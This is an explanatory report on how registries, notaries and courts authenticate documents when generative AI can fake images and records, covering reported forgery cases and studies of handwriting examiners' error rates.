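# Authenticating wills, deeds and court documents when AI can forge handwriting and records

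## How institutions decide that a document is genuine

Authenticating a document means establishing that it is what someone claims it is. A probate registry, which confirms a will after a death, must satisfy itself that the dead person signed the will. A notary, an official who certifies signatures, must know who is signing. Land registries change the registered owner of a house on the basis of a signed deed, and courts decide disputes using letters and minutes that the judge has never seen before. These institutions cannot fully investigate every document, so they accept most documents on signs of genuineness, such as a signature, a seal or a witness's name and address. Faking those signs used to take skill, time or money, but generative models, which are AI systems that produce new images, text or files from examples or instructions, have made several of them easy to fake.

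### Authenticity, truth and originals

Kastenhofer (2015), in *The logic of archival authenticity*, quotes the definition of an authentic record in ISO 15489, the international standard on records management. The record must be what it purports to be, the person it names must have created or sent it, and that person must have done so at the stated time. (Kastenhofer objects that the first condition already contains the other two.)

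Establishing that a document is genuine does not establish that its contents are true. *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989), an essay on the discipline that scholars founded in the seventeenth century to tell real charters from forged ones, gives the example of a genuine birth certificate with an accidental error in the date of birth. A forged document can also be accurate. Medieval landowners whose charters had burned sometimes made replacements with counterfeit seals to record rights that they really held. An official who finds a bank statement authentic knows that the bank issued it, but still has to check whether the salary payments on it came from a real employer.

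The evidence available also depends on whether the official has an original, a scan or a born-digital file. An original is the physical sheet that someone signed, and a scan is an image of such a sheet. A born-digital file never had a paper original; the Society of American Archivists' *born digital* entry defines the term as "originating in a computer environment". Deeds can now be born digital. HM Land Registry, the registry for England and Wales, announced in *Electronic signatures in practice* (2020) that it accepts transfers, leases and mortgages with a witnessed electronic signature.

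### Four grounds, shown on one deed

Institutions accept a document as genuine on four main grounds: someone saw it signed, it came from proper custody, its physical features match, or its issuer's records confirm it. Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, *Authenticating or Identifying Evidence*, sets out what a party must show to authenticate a document in court and gives examples of all four.

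Suppose that in 1991 Margaret Hale sold a house in Kent, kept the field behind it, and signed a deed giving the buyer a right of way across the field. Thirty-five years later, the field's new owner says the deed is a forgery.

The buyer might start with the person who watched Hale sign. Under the *Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989*, an individual who makes a deed must normally sign it in front of a witness, who attests the signature by signing to confirm having seen it made. If that witness is alive and remembers the occasion, a court can hear the evidence directly. HM Land Registry's routine checks are less thorough. According to The Law Society's *What's the procedure for executing a deed of transfer?*, the registry checks that a witness has signed, that the signature clearly records the witnessing of each person's signature, and that the witness's name and address are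 legible. None of these checks involves contacting the witness, so they may not catch a forger who invents a neighbour's signature as well as Hale's.

Custody concerns where the deed has been kept since 1991. If it comes from the strongroom of the solicitors who handled the sale, it has been where a genuine deed would be, out of reach of people with a motive to alter it. Under the *Evidence Act 1995* in New South Wales, if a document more than 20 years old comes from proper custody, the court presumes that it is what it purports to be and that its signatures and attestations are valid, unless someone proves otherwise. England's *Evidence Act 1938* also provides presumptions for documents 20 years old.

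In the ancient world, Duranti writes, a document drew its authenticity from the temple, treasury or public office that preserved it, and people eventually began to deposit forgeries in such places to make them seem genuine. Between 1986 and 1996, the con man John Drewe sold paintings that John Myatt had forged, and backed them with false invoices and letters. By Kastenhofer's account, Drewe had planted these documents in the archives of the Tate Gallery and the Victoria and Albert Museum. The National Archives in London now keeps, as a separate record series, forged papers that investigators removed from its files in 2007. The newspaper Dawn reported that there were 29 of them in 12 files, and that they contained the allegation that Winston Churchill had ordered the murder of Heinrich Himmler.

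Physical features showed that those papers were forged. Letterheads on documents supposedly written in 1945 had been made with a laser printer, which did not exist until the 1970s. A forensic document examiner, a specialist who compares disputed handwriting, signatures, ink and paper with known samples, would check Hale's deed for similar inconsistencies. The ink must be of a kind in use in 1991, as the Society of American Archivists' *authenticity* entry notes, and the wording should fit other documents from the period already accepted as genuine. The examiner would also compare the signature with Hale's known signatures and look for the dents that a pen leaves in paper.

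The remaining ground is agreement with a record kept elsewhere. For a birth certificate or a bank statement, the official can ask the issuer whether its records agree. A private deed has no such issuer, and the nearest equivalent is the office that registered it. HM Land Registry's *Where are my title deeds, and do I need them?* (2018) explains that the registry takes in the original deeds when a property first enters the register, copies some of them and sends the originals back. If it copied Hale's deed in 1991, anyone can compare that copy with the sheet now in dispute. English law has long let such copies stand in for the document itself. The *Evidence Act 1851* makes examined or certified copies of public documents admissible. The comparison would expose a right of way added in 2025, but not a deed that was already a forgery in 1991, because the registry's copy would match it.

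Officials can also use this ground in a weaker way, by looking at the issuer's seal without contacting the issuer. Under Rule 902 of the same American rules, a paper needs no outside evidence of authenticity to be admitted in court if it has a seal "purporting to be" that of a US public body and a signature purporting to attest it. The other side may still challenge the paper there.

### What a scan destroys

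If the buyer has only a scan of Hale's deed, an examiner can still make some comparison of the handwriting but can't date the ink or feel for dents in the paper. The witness can still testify, and the registry's copy still exists. Thirty-five years in a strongroom are evidence that the paper deed is genuine, but they support an image emailed last week only if someone trustworthy can say when they made the image and from what. A certified copy provides this evidence, because a named person states that they compared the copy with the original. A born-digital deed never had any ink, so examiners have to rely on the file's own data, which sometimes includes a digital signature (a cryptographic code showing which key signed the file and that it has not changed since).

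Institutions moved away from paper for convenience, well before generative models could forge documents. Land Registry's *Supporting documents with applications* (2014) told applicants that certified copies were enough for any change to a property already on the register, and that staff would destroy posted originals after scanning them. From 2016 until 1 October 2024, conveyancers, the lawyers who handle property sales, could also register a property for the first time using only certified copies. HM Land Registry's *We'll need the original deeds* (2024) gives reasons other than forgery for ending this option, chiefly fewer queries to applicants and better scans for its own records. Staff normally scan the deeds on arrival, return them at once and process the application from the scans. Under Rule 1003, American courts admit a duplicate on the same terms as the original unless there is a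 genuine question about the original's authenticity or using the duplicate would be unfair.

### What generative models can make

Of the four AI abilities that matter for documents, the most familiar is generating a complete picture of a certificate, receipt or letter, including the creases and shadows of a photographed sheet. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* showed OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, producing plausible images of degrees, prescriptions and bank transfers in seconds.

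A local AI edit, also called inpainting, replaces a small part of a genuine image, such as a date or a sum, with generated pixels. Forgers have long made similar changes by hand. In 2011 an archivist at the US National Archives noticed that the 5 in "1865" on a pardon by Abraham Lincoln was darker than the other digits. Someone had changed a 4 to a 5 with a fountain pen, which made the pardon appear to be one of Lincoln's last acts before his assassination. A model that edits a scan can avoid such a difference by matching the colour of the surrounding ink.

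Many bank statements and official letters are created as PDFs that store their words as characters, so editing the text doesn't require retouching an image. An AI system that can operate software can change a name or a figure in the file and keep the totals and layout consistent.

Models can also take samples of a person's handwriting and produce images of new words in a similar hand. To pass off such an image as an original, a forger still has to get it onto paper in convincing ink, which gives an examiner physical evidence to study.

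All four affect only how a document looks. None of them puts a matching copy of Hale's deed into the registry's files or makes an honest witness remember a signing that never took place. An official who checks only that a scan looks right and has a witness's signature in the proper place is relying on the part of the evidence that has become easiest to fake.

### Errors and base rates

Any check can flag a genuine document as forged (a false positive), which may delay a widow's inheritance, or pass a forged document as genuine (a false negative), which may give her house to a stranger. An institution therefore has to consider both error rates when it judges a check.

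To judge how likely a flagged document is to be forged, an institution needs to know its check's error rates and the base rate, which is the share of forgeries among all the documents it checks. If an office receives 10,000 documents and 100 are forged, the base rate is 1%. A check that misses 10% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of genuine documents would catch 90 forgeries and flag 495 genuine documents, so only about 15% of the flagged documents would be forged. If only 10 of the 10,000 were forged, the same check would catch 9 and still flag about 500 genuine documents. Fewer than 2% of the flagged documents would then be forged, so a clerk who treated every flag as proof of fraud would nearly always accuse an honest applicant.

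As the base rate of forgery rises, each alarm is more likely to be correct, but the check also misses more forgeries. If 1,000 of the 10,000 documents were forged, it would miss 100. The Decoder notes that even if detection rates hold steady, more fakes will get past as the volume of cheap generated documents grows.

### Why the price of a forgery matters

Courts in several countries treat a document as authentic unless the other side objects in time. *Authenticity of disclosed documents and AI* (Hopkins and Carvalho, 2026) attributes this practice to a belief that litigants seldom knowingly use fabricated documents, and to two deterrents. A convincing forgery takes time, skill and perhaps a professional's fee, and a litigant caught using one loses credibility and may face sanctions. AI has made convincing forgeries much faster, easier and less expensive to produce.

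A small calculation shows why that could change behaviour. Suppose a forged document would gain its maker £2,000 and has a 30% chance of success, for an average gain of £600. Each attempt also carries a 5% chance of a £10,000 penalty, an average loss of £500. The forgery therefore pays only if it costs less than £100 to make. The cost would deter a forger who had to pay a craftsman £400, but not one who could make the document on a phone in ten minutes.

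The forger's expected gain is small, and institutions can eliminate it. Even if the forgery costs nothing to make, either cutting the chance of success from 30% to 25% or raising the chance of a penalty from 5% to 6% would be enough. At the original rates, at least 65 of every 100 attempts end in a refusal with no further consequence for the forger.

The example assumes that the forger knows the odds, cares only about the average result and has no scruples, and that prison or the end of a career can be given a monetary value. It also holds the odds fixed while the price falls, although a cheaper forgery may be worse and fail more often. The example covers only one attempt, and a hundred such forgeries at £5 each would bring in £9,500 on average only if the hundredth met no more suspicion than the first.

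The potential gain matters too. A 5% chance of selling someone else's £400,000 house is worth £20,000 before any penalty, and a fraudster pursuing that could always afford a good forger. Cheap tools should therefore make the most difference where sums are small and checks are quick. The Decoder gives the examples of small compensation claims, rental payment histories and the first screening of job applications. Hopkins and Carvalho expect a significant increase in forgeries overall because lower prices raise demand, but they do not base this on a count of cases.

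Forgery was easy for some people long before AI. Medieval English clergy, who made up most of the literate population, had the skills and the parchment, and they forged charters for property whose records had burned or never existed. In 1358–59 Duke Rudolf IV of Austria commissioned a set of forged charters that included grants from Julius Caesar and Nero. The poet Petrarch exposed them almost at once, but a later emperor from Rudolf's family made them law in 1453. Gascoigne's *Faking it?* traces cases of allegedly forged evidence in modern courts back 25 years. Kastenhofer calls forgery "a commonplace feature in history", but cannot say how common, since an archive can count only the forgeries that someone has recognised. Registries and courts face the same problem when they try to estimate how many of their own documents are forged.

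## Reported forgeries made with generative AI

In February 2026 prosecutors in Busan, South Korea, announced that they had indicted a 27-year-old man who had stayed out of custody by giving a judge a forged bank certificate. They accuse him of taking about 320 million won (roughly $220,000) from investors between August and October 2025 while posing as a doctor and a rich businessman. When the police applied for a warrant to arrest him, he produced a certificate showing a balance of about 904 million won in an account that held 23 won.

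The judge refused the warrant on the ground that the man could afford to compensate his victims, according to Asia Business Daily's *Posed as a doctor to defraud investors of 320 million won*. Asia Business Daily's *Fraudster Who Fooled Even the Judge With AI-Fabricated Evidence* reports that the police then sent the case to the prosecutors without checking the bank certificate, although they had already found that he had made a medical licence with AI. According to the same article, the bank's website lets anyone holding a certificate enter its serial number to check whether it is genuine. The prosecutors did this and found that the certificate was fake. They then obtained a warrant for the account records, which showed the real balance.

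They had checked because a month had passed and the man had repaid nobody. His forged medical certificate also made them doubt his bank papers, Jung reports in *Man accused of fraud arrested*. A prosecution official said the images were nearly impossible to tell from real ones with the naked eye. That explains why the judge did not detect the forgery by reading the bank certificate, but not why nobody looked up its serial number before the ruling. The look-up doesn't display the balance, so a forger who obtained a genuine certificate and changed only the sum might pass it. Only the account records would then expose him.

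The prosecutors say that he made the certificate on an AI image-generation platform. In February this allegation was still awaiting trial, and the bank's records cannot prove it, because they show that a certificate is false but not how someone made it. The prosecutors' statement also promoted their own work, crediting their supplementary investigation with correcting the court's mistake. Still, investigators had examined the man's other forgeries and named the kind of tool he used, and most of the reports below give less evidence than that.

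In another South Korean case, the Seoul labour office filed a criminal complaint against a restaurant owner in June 2026. He had given an inspector AI-generated bank transfer receipts to show that he had paid overdue wages, according to *Restaurant Owner Caught Using AI to Forge Wage Transfer Records* (Jeong, 2026). Such a forgery is easy to expose because the employees know whether the money arrived. Korea Daily's *Drug offender caught using ChatGPT to forge petition in court* describes an earlier case, in which a man on trial for drug offences used AI to write a fabricated petition and submitted it to prosecutors and a court in November 2023. The article calls this the country's first case of forgery in court with generative AI.

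Korean police have also accepted forged papers that nobody has linked to AI. Asia Business Daily's *Police Cleared '14 Billion Won Fraud' with Forged Documents* reports that officers dropped a case about construction payments based only on documents from the suspect, and that a prosecutor reversed the decision after checking the account records. The mistake was the same as in Busan, and better software for spotting generated images might not have prevented it.

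### Photographs as evidence

On 30 July 2025, a Kentucky family court accepted a photograph of a medicine bottle as evidence in a dispute between divorced parents over time with their children. The mother testified that she had taken one child to an urgent care centre and obtained the medicine in the picture. The father asked the centre and the pharmacy for their records, and both said they had none for that time. Two weeks after the hearing, he asked the court to punish her, alleging that she had altered the picture or made it with AI. She responded with more documents, which he also called fake.

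On 22 August the judge warned that she would go to jail if the documents were false, and her lawyer then conceded that they were false or altered. She pleaded guilty to contempt of court and was sentenced to 45 days. Kentucky's Court of Appeals upheld the sentence in May 2026, in *Adams v. Anderson*. Berman (2026) concludes in *Deepfake Photos Admitted* that a party needs to request records like the clinic's early, because the father apparently had nothing from the clinic when the photograph came up at the first hearing.

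Berman's title goes further than the judgment does. In the passages he quotes, the appeal court calls the documents "fake" and "altered", and mentions AI only when describing the father's allegations. The mother admitted to lying, and the courts did not need to decide what software she had used. An official deciding whether to accept a document does not need to know this either, since a false prescription is worthless however someone made it. The method does matter for judging whether AI has increased the number of forgeries.

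In a rental dispute in Hubei, China, the plaintiff's daughter submitted forged photographs of water and electricity meters, according to the technology site KOCPC. The photographs were marked "Doubao AI generated" in the bottom right-hand corner. Doubao is a Chinese chatbot that also makes images. The judge refused to accept the photographs, said that the daughter had forged important evidence and formally admonished her. Chinese outlets reported the case in the last days of December 2025.

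The Hubei case is firm evidence of AI use, because the label names the tool, but it is probably a poor guide to more careful forgers. It also shows that a common source for such incidents can contain errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports about AI and summarises them by machine. In its entry *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case*, the summary correctly records that the judge detected the forgery, but the explanation below it states that the evidence "misled the court". The headlines listed on the same page contradict that explanation, so it would be wrong to count Hubei among the courts that AI has deceived.

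### Where the link to AI is weak

In Florida, a woman from Naples spent two days in jail over a text message that she says she never sent. She was already under an order not to contact her former boyfriend after a fight between them, and he told the authorities that she had broken it by texting him. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but only after eight months, as CivAI and the National Center for State Courts' *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* (2026) recounts. (CivAI demonstrates what AI tools can do, and the National Center supports American state courts.)

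The woman told LaGrone, in *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail*, that nobody could produce the original message or its metadata, the data that a phone stores about when and how a message was sent. "Everything was a screenshot," she said. By her account, someone should have done the basic check of examining the phones before arresting her. Her former boyfriend denies creating the message. The dropped charges are consistent with a forgery, but prosecutors also drop cases that they merely cannot prove. The case shows how much harm an unexamined screenshot can do, but even if the message was forged, it is poor evidence about AI, because people could fake screenshots of text messages long before generative models existed.

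LaGrone also covers a better-supported case from St. Petersburg, Florida, where a court convicted a woman of using AI to create a photograph of a man she had accused of burglary and rape. She had admitted to police, on video, that she had lied.

In November 2026, the Allahabad High Court, the highest court of the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, encountered a suspected AI forgery. The document was a high school marksheet, the official record of a pupil's exam results, submitted to the court's Lucknow bench. The court ordered a senior police officer to find out how it was made. Upadhyay (2026), in *AI-Generated Marksheet Produced Before Court?*, writes that the marksheet "apparently appeared" to be AI-generated, but the order to investigate does not confirm this. According to Amar Ujala's *लखनऊ* (2026), a Hindi news report, the court said that submitting forged or AI-generated documents harms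 its dignity and weakens litigants' trust in justice.

Forged marksheets are not new to these judges. ThePrint's *Allahabad HC denies bail to advocate accused of forging Class 12 marksheet* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the same High Court refused bail to a lawyer whom prosecutors accuse of using a forged marksheet to register with the state bar council. The allegation in that case is of ordinary forgery. A school board can normally confirm its own results, so a court can decide whether the marks are real without first settling whether AI was used.

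The most damaging Indian forgery of the year has no established link to AI. India's Department of Telecommunications blocked 95 websites because of a forged Allahabad High Court order dated 14 August 2026. The department could have asked the court's registry whether the order existed. According to Mehta, in *Uttar Pradesh Police Register FIR After Fake Allahabad High Court Order*, the forgery surfaced only because a Reuters journalist asked for verification. A second order, supposedly from the Rajasthan High Court, had led to the blocking of 34 more sites. The police opened a case against unknown persons, and any statement about the forgers' tools is a guess until they are found.

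Fraudsters sent a man in Batman, a city in south-eastern Turkey, fake court papers over WhatsApp and threatened him with imprisonment unless he paid 30,000 lira. His lawyer stopped the fraud before it succeeded. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Court Documents Used in Fraud Attempt in Batman, Turkey* attributes the papers to "AI and deepfake technology" but gives no grounds for this. "Deepfake" usually means a synthetic face or voice, and a fake court letter requires neither. The case should therefore count as a forgery in which the use of AI is unproven.

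### Wills, deeds and handwriting

In *New AI Tools Facilitate Deed Fraud*, Lvoff (2024) writes that AI makes deed theft easier for criminals, then offers Spelling Manor, a Los Angeles mansion priced at $137.5 million, as "a notable case". The owner alleges that fraudulent documents filed against the property blocked a sale and made him lose offers, including one from the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The article does not connect those documents with AI. It cites no examination of them and identifies no suspect or tool. The method it describes relies on false identity papers and forged signatures, both of which predate computers. The article appears on the website of Experian, a credit-reporting company that sells fraud-prevention services to lenders.

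Lvoff's other example is Graceland, Elvis Presley's former home. In 2024 a sham lender claimed that Presley's late daughter had put the house up as collateral for a loan, and tried to auction it. His granddaughter Riley Keough sued, a judge halted the sale, and authorities charged a woman who allegedly forged the documents and posed as the lender's staff. Again, the article gives no evidence that AI was used, only a headline about it.

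None of the cases in this section is a confirmed AI forgery of a will, deed, notarial act or handwriting. They mainly involve images of certificates, receipts, messages and household objects. One possible reason is that forgers have less use for AI where institutions require ink on paper, and often a witness as well.

Forged wills may also be rare among the reports because relatives and registries seldom recognise them. The Busan certificate was detected because a bank could look up its serial number, and the Kentucky photograph because a clinic and a pharmacy kept records. A homemade will has no issuer to ask, and the only person certain to know whether the signature is genuine has died. The reports are compatible with both this explanation and the possibility that few people use AI to forge wills.

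Some American judges worry about forgeries that enter official files. Erica Yew, a judge of the Santa Clara County Superior Court in California, has described how someone could generate a false vehicle ownership record and present it to a county clerk who lacks the expertise to recognise it. The clerk would enter it in the records, and the forger could then obtain a certified copy, which courts normally trust. CivAI and the National Center for State Courts see the same risk in other papers that clerks process administratively, including probate filings. Yew's example is hypothetical, but John Drewe planted false records in the archives of two London museums without using AI.

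### Invented citations are a different problem

News coverage often groups forged evidence with court filings that cite nonexistent cases. Chatbots produce these citations by mistake, and lawyers or litigants usually file them through carelessness. In *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215*, Grimshaw (2026), an English county court judge, dealt with a typical example in a dispute over the return of goods. A firm of solicitors had filed appeal papers that cited a case called *C v C* for two points of law. The reference number belonged to a different case, about disclosure in family proceedings. Another page contained the phrase "your client was a litigant in person", which looked like a chatbot's advice to a lawyer. The solicitor responsible apologised and accepted that a paralegal might have used AI.

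Those papers were authentic, since they came from the firm that filed them and the solicitor took responsibility for them, but their contents were wrong. Looking up the reference number exposed the error, which checks of handwriting or file data would have missed. The Busan certificate was inauthentic because the bank it named had never issued it. A court that treats the two as one problem may require lawyers to declare their use of AI, which would not stop a litigant from submitting a forged bank statement.

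Fake citations are far easier to count than forged evidence, because they appear in filings that an opponent can check against published law reports. By February 2026, CivAI and the National Center for State Courts put the American total at more than 350 cases involving people without lawyers and more than 200 involving legal professionals. They knew of no confirmed case of a lawyer knowingly submitting AI-generated evidence. A Seoul judge told The Korea Herald (*AI ‘ghost cases’ haunt South Korean courtrooms*, 2026) that he used to point out non-existent cases in footnotes, but that there were now too many.

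### What case reports cannot show

No comparable count of forged evidence exists. Yew knew of no central repository where courts could report such incidents, so a forgery becomes known if a judge writes about it, prosecutors issue a statement or a journalist reports it. Many small disputes end without any of these. American figures are poor even for ordinary deed fraud, which the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center does not track separately, according to Lvoff. Lee (2026), in *How AI reshapes criminal investigations for South Korean prosecutors*, writes that South Korea's prosecution service is developing tools to detect AI forgeries in response to their growing use in criminal cases. Their use may well be growing, but investigators will also find more AI forgeries once they start looking for them.

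The number of news stories does not show how many forgeries occur. The OECD's page on the Hubei case lists 18 articles from three days, all about one set of photographs or prompted by it. News outlets widely report amusing failures, but not a forged payslip that a letting agent quietly rejects.

The forgeries that people detect are also likely to be worse than the ones they miss. If litigants submitted 100 crude forgeries and 100 good ones, and courts caught 80 of the crude ones and 5 of the good ones, the public would hear of at most 85 forgeries, 94% of them crude. The other 95 good ones would have succeeded. These numbers are invented, but crude forgeries will be overrepresented among detected cases whenever courts catch them at a higher rate. The watermark in Hubei and the stiff, repetitive video in the Californian case *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* are therefore poor evidence of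 what a careful forger can do.

Genuine documents can also be reported as AI forgeries. Once people expect such forgeries, a litigant can dismiss an inconvenient document as AI-generated, and a newspaper may repeat the allegation. A report that someone used AI is most credible when it rests on a confession, a label added by the AI tool, or data recovered from the forger's device or account. Odd wording or an image that looks too smooth is much weaker evidence.

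Nobody can work out from the published cases what share of documents are forged, because the cases are an incomplete count of forgeries and leave out the genuine documents submitted alongside them. A registry could estimate its own rate by taking a random sample of the documents it has already accepted and asking each issuer whether its records agree. That would give a usable estimate for bank statements and certificates, but it would miss wills and private deeds.

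## Examining disputed handwriting and signatures

Wills and private deeds have no issuer to ask, so disputes about them often depend on handwriting. In the example of the 1991 deed, the field's new owner says that Margaret Hale never signed it. A forensic document examiner would usually approach that claim in four stages: analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification (ACE-V). *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) calls this the predominant method. The examiner studies the disputed writing and the known samples separately, compares them side by side, and decides what conclusion the similarities and differences support. A second examiner then checks the result.

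### Collecting known samples

The examiner first needs writing that is certainly Hale's. It has to be the same type as the disputed writing, so the examiner would compare a signature with other signatures, not with a letter handwritten in capitals. It should also date from roughly the same period, because handwriting changes over the years. *Handwriting Examiners in the Digital Age*, from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out both requirements. Old cheques, a passport application and other papers from the 1991 sale would be suitable.

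One sample of Hale's signature is not enough, because nobody signs the same way twice. The examiner has to learn how much her signature normally varied before deciding whether the one on the deed falls outside that range. If Hale is alive, she could provide a new sample, but it would show how she signs 35 years after the date on the deed, and she could alter her signature if she knew why the examiner wanted it.

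During analysis, the examiner asks whether each item is an original, whether the writer wrote it freely and naturally, and whether it contains enough writing. ASB's *Standard for Examination of Handwritten Items* (2022), the American standard, includes this judgement of sufficiency in its procedures. Examiners still rely on their expertise to decide how much is enough. Hicklin and colleagues note that no precise threshold exists, and NIST hosts a request for research on the amount and complexity of writing an examiner needs.

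A registrar or judge can check where the known samples came from without any training in handwriting. The report should list each sample with its date and source. If a buyer supplied all of the seller's "known" signatures, and the same person forged both those and the deed, the signatures will match even though the seller wrote none of them.

### What paper shows and a scan loses

Examiners compare letter spacing, the way letters join, the length of tails and upstrokes, and many other features. A careful forger can see most of these too. Emily Will, an examiner in North Carolina, told NIST that she cares less about how a signature looks than about how someone made it. Hale may have formed her "a" anticlockwise and lifted her pen only once, after the "M". A person copying the shape may go round the other way or stop halfway to check the genuine signature. Copying is also slower than signing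 your own name out of habit. Where the writer hesitates, the pen leaves tiny puddles of ink that show under a microscope.

An original offers more kinds of evidence than a copy. The depth of the pen's groove shows how hard the writer pressed, and the crossing of two lines may show which came first. Two inks that look identical in daylight can look different under infrared light, which might reveal that someone added a right of way to a deed with another pen. The sheet may also have indentations from writing on a page above it.

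A scan keeps the shapes, proportions, slant and spacing of the handwriting. Depending on its resolution, it may also show some gaps and the direction of movement. At 300 pixels per inch, a common setting, each pixel covers about 0.085 mm, so a ballpoint line half a millimetre wide is about six pixels across and a small ink puddle may disappear into it. A scan does not preserve the pen's groove, the indentations or the ink's response to infrared.

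A worse problem with scans is that someone could copy a genuine signature from one of Hale's letters onto an image of a deed. An examiner comparing the handwriting would correctly conclude that Hale wrote the signature, even though she had never seen the deed. Detecting the copying requires examining the digital file, which is a separate speciality.

Showing Hale the scan and asking whether the signature is hers would help little. In *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)*, people correctly told genuine from simulated versions of their own signatures only 57.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Hale's memory of whether she ever sold a right of way is probably better evidence than her opinion of the image.

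### Weighing the explanations

A resemblance between two signatures means little until the examiner says what else could have produced it. ENFSI (2024), the network of European forensic laboratories, requires evaluations to weigh the findings under competing propositions that fit the case and to use a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the findings are under one proposition than under the other.

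If the signature on the deed closely resembles Hale's, that is strong evidence she signed it when the only alternative is a stranger who had never seen her signature. But if someone may have copied her signature from a letter, the resemblance doesn't help, because a copy would also look like hers. Only signs of slow drawing, such as the ink puddles, would then distinguish a copy from a genuine signature. Even those signs could mislead if Hale was ill, since a person signing in a hospital bed may produce a shaky line much like a forger's. Hale might also have disguised her own signature so that she could deny it later.

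The explanations compared in a handwriting report deserve the closest reading. A report that compares "Hale signed" only with "someone else signed" may address an easier question than the one in dispute.

Most examiners state their conclusion in words chosen from a scale. In the study by Hicklin and colleagues, just over half of the examiners normally used a nine-level scale, and 88% did not use likelihood ratios or other probability measures. NIST reports that a group of outside experts advised examiners to avoid absolute terms and give relative probabilities. That is hard to do in a single case, because the examiner needs to know how common each feature is among other writers. Technology Networks' *Forensic Handwriting Analysis Evidence Requires Caution* describes a study in which experts showed some skill at estimating this, but made enough errors that the researcher Martire urged caution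 about likelihood ratios based on experience.

### How often examiners are wrong

In 2022, Hicklin and colleagues published the largest test of handwriting examiners so far, funded by the FBI. They recruited 86 practising examiners and assigned each of them 100 comparisons of handwriting from a set of 230 writers. The same person had written both the disputed and the known samples in 44 of the comparisons, and different people had written them in the other 56. The examiners did not know these proportions. They worked from scans and chose one of five answers for each comparison.

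| Examiner's conclusion | When the writer was the same | When the writers were different | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the known writer | 54.0% | 3.1% | 17 to 1 for the same writer |
| Probably written by the known writer | 34.3% | 4.8% | 7 to 1 for the same writer |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% | 1.7 to 1 for different writers |
| Probably not written by the known writer | 2.1% | 47.8% | 23 to 1 for different writers |
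| Not written by the known writer | 1.1% | 29.6% | 27 to 1 for different writers |

In the study, a "false positive" is a wrong match, and the rate was 3.1%. For a disputed deed, a wrong match would let a forgery through, which document checks generally class as a false negative. A wrong exclusion, which had a rate of 1.1%, would cause an office to reject a genuine deed.

The last column shows one percentage divided by the other. Examiners answered "written by the known writer" in 54.0% of the same-writer comparisons and 3.1% of the different-writer comparisons, so they were about 17 times as likely (54.0 / 3.1) to give that answer when one person had written both samples.

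The likelihood ratio of 17 multiplies the odds set by the other evidence. The odds that Hale signed are therefore 17 to 1, a probability of about 95%, only if the other evidence leaves the question even. Suppose the witness cannot be traced and the deed turned up in the buyer's kitchen drawer, so that a judge would otherwise give only a 1 in 10 chance that Hale signed. The odds then start at 1 to 9, and the examiner's answer raises them to 17 to 9, a probability of about 65%.

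An examiner's "probably not" was almost as informative as a "not", at 23 to 1 compared with 27 to 1. The examiners seem to have been more cautious than necessary about ruling a writer out. An official who treats "probably not" as noncommittal is ignoring good evidence.

These are averages, and the examiners varied widely. Eight of them made 61 of the 114 wrong matches. The examiner with the highest rate of wrong matches made them on 24% of the different-writer samples, but also correctly matched 92% of the same-writer samples, far above average. A match by that examiner has a likelihood ratio of less than 4. Most of the wrong matches were on comparisons that the examiner had rated easy or very easy. When the samples came from a pair of twins, examiners wrongly matched them 8.7% of the time.

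Examiners' accuracy varied with their training. The 63 examiners who had at least two years of supervised training, and had not testified while still in training, were right in 95.2% of their definite matches. The other 23 were right in 89.6%. Hicklin and colleagues found no sign that years of experience or frequency of casework affected performance, so a court choosing between experts learns more by asking who trained them than by asking how long they have worked as examiners.

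### The argument over the error rate

Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the 3.1% error rate makes examiners look too good. This rate counts "no conclusion" answers in the total and leaves out wrong "probably" answers, which could still harm an innocent person. Kukucka calculated 8.2% after changing both. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, corrected this to 9.3% and noted that they had already reported it among other figures, but they rejected using it alone to summarize the results.

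Both figures are correct, but they apply to different decisions. The 3.1% applies to an office that acts only on definite matches. An office that would register a deed on the strength of "probably written" should expect an error rate closer to 9.3%. Counting "written" and "probably written" together as a yes also changes the likelihood ratio, to about 11 to 1 (88.3% against 7.9%). *A comparative review of error rates in forensic handwriting examination* (Crot and Marquis, 2024) used fifteen indicators to compare studies like this one, which suggests that a single error rate conveys little.

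Kukucka also argued that many examiners skipped comparisons, which they cannot do in real cases. The reply is convincing on this point because participants could not choose which comparisons to do, and the order of the assignments kept the difficulty representative even for those who stopped halfway. The two sides also disagree about verification, the fourth stage of the method, which the study left out. A second examiner would catch some errors, but Kukucka notes that blind verification, where the second examiner does not know the first one's answer, is rare in practice.

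The comparisons were hard in some ways, because the researchers chose different writers with similar handwriting and nobody saw an original. But people wrote every sample naturally, without imitating anyone or disguising their writing, and no comparison involved a signature. The ratio of 17 to 1 therefore applies to whether a particular person or someone with similar handwriting wrote a page. It does not apply to a skilled copy of Hale's signature, and it is not evidence about handwriting from a generative model.

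### Signatures, forgery and disguise

In a smaller study of signatures, *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability to distinguish genuine, disguised…*, Scurich, Angel and colleagues (2024) gave nine comparisons to 45 examiners from nine countries and to 101 novices. They measured sensitivity and specificity, which together show how often people were right about genuine signatures and about forged ones.

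Examiners did worst on simple signatures, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 73%. The figures were 79% and 95% for signatures of medium complexity, and 79% and 83% for the most complex. A simple signature has less for a forger to copy or an examiner to compare. Examiners outperformed novices on the medium and complex signatures but did no better on the simple ones. If Hale signed with a single loop and a line, an examiner's opinion may add little.

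Examiners recognised only 11% of the disguised signatures, and the complexity of the signature made no difference. A person who signs a loan agreement in an unusual hand, intending to disown it later, therefore has a good chance of persuading an examiner that someone else signed. Watching the person sign, or checking their identity at the time, is much better protection than having the signature examined later.

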